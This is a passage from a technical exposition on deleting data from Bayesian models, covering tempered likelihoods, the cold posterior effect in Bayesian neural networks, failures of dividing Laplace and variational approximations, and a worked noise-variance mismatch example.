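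Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, shows that the rule fails for a standard linear regression with normal noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, the check gives the same p-value for every η. If the variance is unknown and the prior is the usual noninformative one, the p-value depends on η, the number of observations and the number of coefficients, but not on the data. The rule typically selects the smallest η on the list. In Le's simulations, this choice made 90% prediction intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from a learning rate chosen on held-out data.

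If the learning rate η doesn't depend on the data's values, it can't retain information about the removed observation's value after deletion. The analyst could get the same benefit more easily by fixing a sensible η in advance.

### Cold posteriors in neural networks

A training procedure can also include tempering that the description of the model doesn't mention. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that such networks classify images much better when the posterior is "cold", meaning that the training procedure raises it to the power 1/T for a temperature T below 1. Aitchison (2020) notes in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that many earlier papers had used similar adjustments without always emphasising how much they mattered.

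A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. For a normal prior, this changes only the variance. At T = 0.1, each observation's likelihood counts ten times, so dividing by the plain likelihood once leaves nine of the ten copies. The last row of the table shows how little effect this division has when the prior is left unchanged.

Researchers disagree about why cold posteriors work. Aitchison argues that the plain likelihood is wrong for image datasets because they are curated. Suppose three people label each picture and the dataset includes only the pictures on which all three agree. If a network gives a 0.9 probability to one person choosing "cat", it should give 0.9³, or 0.73, to all three doing so. With S labellers, the correct likelihood is the single-labeller likelihood raised to the power S.

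Under this explanation, the divisor depends on what someone wants to delete. Removing one person's label requires dividing by the single-labeller likelihood, while removing the picture requires dividing by the cube of that likelihood. If a developer deletes all three labels but keeps the picture in the curated set, the labellers' agreement is still evidence. When a network gives one of two possible labels probability p, the probability that all three labellers agree is p³ + (1 − p)³, which is 0.73 when p = 0.9 and 0.25 when p = 0.5. Keeping the picture therefore still gives more posterior weight to networks that are confident about it.

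Aitchison tested the explanation on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 classifications each. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three for the images on which people agreed most, but by only about 20% for randomly chosen images. A second test used 10,000 everyday photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. The benefit of a cold posterior almost disappeared when the network learned from all the labels instead of one per photograph.

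A rival explanation is data augmentation, in which a network also learns from altered copies of each picture, such as mirror images. Usually, training averages the log-likelihood over the copies. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original picture and 0.6 for its mirror image. The picture then contributes a likelihood factor equal to the square root of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.73. Dividing by the original's 0.9 would leave a factor of 0.82, which varies with the network's weights. Exact deletion therefore requires a record of the copies and how training weighted them.

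*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) reviews the evidence on whether data augmentation explains the cold posterior effect. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues repeated Wenzel's experiments without augmentation, and the benefit of a cold posterior disappeared. In 2022, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues showed that the usual implementation of augmentation undercounts the training data, which a lower temperature can correct. But in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021), networks that handle augmentation with a valid likelihood still performed better with cold posteriors.

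The cold posterior effect now seems unlikely to have a single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior could each produce it, though it didn't find the effect in a real curated dataset. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior fits the training data too loosely, and Marek and colleagues think this is what the various causes have in common. The debate continues. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports better performance at lower temperatures in networks that learn to play simple video games, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both the priors and the methods of inference.

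Computing the fixed-choice posterior requires dividing out whatever factor the training procedure multiplied in for the deleted observation, even if nobody knows why that factor worked. Knowing why matters more for a full rerun, because the developer might have chosen a different temperature without the removed data.

Marek and colleagues propose replacing the cold posterior with an ordinary likelihood and a better prior. Their prior favours networks that make confident predictions on the training pictures, so each picture adds a factor to the prior as well as the likelihood. In the simplest version with two labels, this factor might be [p(1 − p)]^(−0.5), where p is the predicted probability of one label. It is 3.3 when p = 0.9 and 2 when p = 0.5, though their practical version limits how large it can become. Dividing out the label's likelihood leaves this factor in the prior, so a complete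 deletion has to remove it too.

### Dividing an approximate posterior

Exact posteriors are rarely available for neural networks, so developers use approximations. The Laplace approximation is a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak, whose precision matches the curvature there. Variational inference chooses, from a convenient family, the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior.

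Even a good approximation to a posterior can fail when it is divided by a likelihood. The experiment with seven successes and three failures gave a Beta(8, 4) posterior, with mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.131. Suppose we approximate it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, restricted to values between 0 and 1, and then delete one success by dividing by θ. The exact density falls to zero as θ approaches 0, but the normal density is still positive at 0, at about two millionths of its peak, so dividing it by θ gives a function with an infinite integral.

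Software might not detect this, because it would probably never evaluate values so close to 0. Ignoring them gives a mean of about 0.64, which matches the mean of the exact Beta(7, 4).

Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022) explain in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* that dividing out a factor that wasn't in the approximation gives either no distribution or the wrong one. In a linear regression with five observations, they "deleted" a sixth that had never been included and got a meaningless posterior.

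They also give an example in which the posterior did include the removed factors, but the approximation had lost part of the prior. The prior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²), and two observations contribute exp(−(θ + 1)²) and exp(−(θ − 1)²). The exact posterior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ − 0.5θ²), and its Laplace approximation is a normal distribution with mean 0 and precision 1. Each observation has precision 2, so dividing one out of the approximation leaves a precision of −1. Exact deletion would still give a proper distribution because the θ⁴ term keeps the integral finite, but the Laplace approximation has discarded that term.

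Rawat and colleagues then tested deletion on a neural network with 50 hidden units. The network learned a sine wave from 300 noisy points, and they deleted the 200 in the middle, leaving 50 on each side. A network retrained on the remaining 100 points becomes much less certain in the gap.

The Laplace method looks for the weights that maximise the old log posterior minus the log-likelihood of the deleted points, then subtracts the deleted points' curvature from the precision. With suitable settings, it shifted the predictions slightly and widened the uncertainty in the gap. The variational method sometimes gave a posterior that looked nothing like the retrained one, with predictions that missed some of the retained points. Both methods were very sensitive to a setting that controls how far the network can move from the old posterior. The comparison used plots instead of error measurements,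 so the experiment shows that these failures can happen but not how large they typically are.

### Limiting deletion to well-supported values

Nguyen and colleagues proposed two ways to make variational deletion more stable. Both rely on the observation that variational approximations are usually least accurate where the approximate density of θ is low.

The first is an adjusted likelihood, which divides by the removed likelihood where the approximate density is more than a fraction λ of its peak, and by 1 elsewhere. With λ = 0, the deletion applies everywhere, and with λ = 1 it has no effect. In the normal approximation to Beta(8, 4), setting λ to 10⁻⁵ stops the division below θ = 0.04 and makes the total finite.

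The second remedy reverses the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the method minimises. The standard version draws samples from the candidate posterior, which can move into regions where the original approximation was poor. The reverse version draws samples from the original approximation and weights each by the reciprocal of the removed likelihood, as in the leave-one-out shortcut. Fewer than one draw in a million from the normal approximation would be below 0.04, so the problem near 0 would rarely affect the answer. But this protection depends on drawing a limited number of samples, because a single draw close enough to 0 could dominate the estimate.

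In one test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to separate yellow and blue points, then deleted a group that was mostly yellow. The standard version with λ = 0 overcorrected and classified that area as probably blue. This is the same type of error as the mean of −1.5 in the tempered example, because the deleted data end up counting as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The reverse version came much closer to the retrained classifier without adjusting the likelihood.

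The largest test used about two million flights and deleted 100,000 of them from a model with 50 unknowns. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the retrained model was 4,344 before deletion. It fell to between 1,943 and 2,630 with the standard method and to between 367 and 455 with the reverse method, depending on λ.

The reverse method therefore removed about 90% of the divergence, but the remaining 367 was still large. Moving each of 50 independent normal variables by 3.8 standard deviations would produce the same divergence.

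Random deletions are a weaker test because they hardly change the model. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted 10,000 of 60,000 clothing images, the reverse method's labels matched the retrained model's for 99.34% of test images and the original model's for 99.22%, a difference of only 12 images out of 10,000. With 412 of 1,372 banknotes deleted at random, neither method clearly improved on leaving the model alone when the approximation was a normal distribution, but both worked well with a more flexible family of distributions.

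Using a more flexible approximation therefore probably helps more than carefully tuning λ. Montcho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, because the standard objective targets the correct retained-data posterior only if the original posterior is exact. Rawat and colleagues warn that approximation errors can accumulate over repeated deletions.

### A revised noise level

A developer can also create a mismatch by changing the model between learning and deletion. Suppose the laboratory fitted the readings 0, 0, 0 and 6 without tempering, using a noise variance of 1, which gave a posterior with precision 5 and mean 1.2. It later decides that the instrument's noise variance is 4 and enters this value in its software without refitting the posterior. When the laboratory then deletes the 6, the software divides the posterior by a likelihood with precision 0.25 instead of 1. The mean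 falls to 0.95 instead of 0, and three quarters of the reading's weight remains.

If the laboratory had instead revised the variance down to 0.5, the software would have subtracted a precision of 2 and moved the mean to −2. In general, learning with variance s and deleting with variance u leaves the reading's likelihood with exponent 1 − s/u. This is equivalent to the earlier mistake, because changing the variance of a normal likelihood has the same effect on θ as tempering it.

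The laboratory may want one of two corrections. Dividing by the original likelihood gives the fixed-choice posterior, with precision 4 and mean 0. To apply the revised variance of 4 to the retained readings as well, the laboratory then has to reduce each reading's contribution to the precision from 1 to 0.25, for a total precision of 1.75. It can do this without the readings if it knows that they all had the same noise variance. It subtracts the prior's precision of 1 from 4, divides the remaining 3 by 4 and adds the prior's precision back. If the readings had different variances, it needs a record of each one.

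The revised variance may depend on the removed reading. If the laboratory raised its estimate because of the 6, a variance of 4 would be unjustified in a full rerun on three zeros.

The simplest safeguard is to store the exact likelihood function with each observation when the model learns from it, including the learning rate, the noise level and any altered copies of the observation. This takes little space for most statistical models, but the record must contain enough information about the observation to reconstruct its likelihood. The laboratory must therefore keep some information about the 6 until the deletion is finished, then delete that record too.
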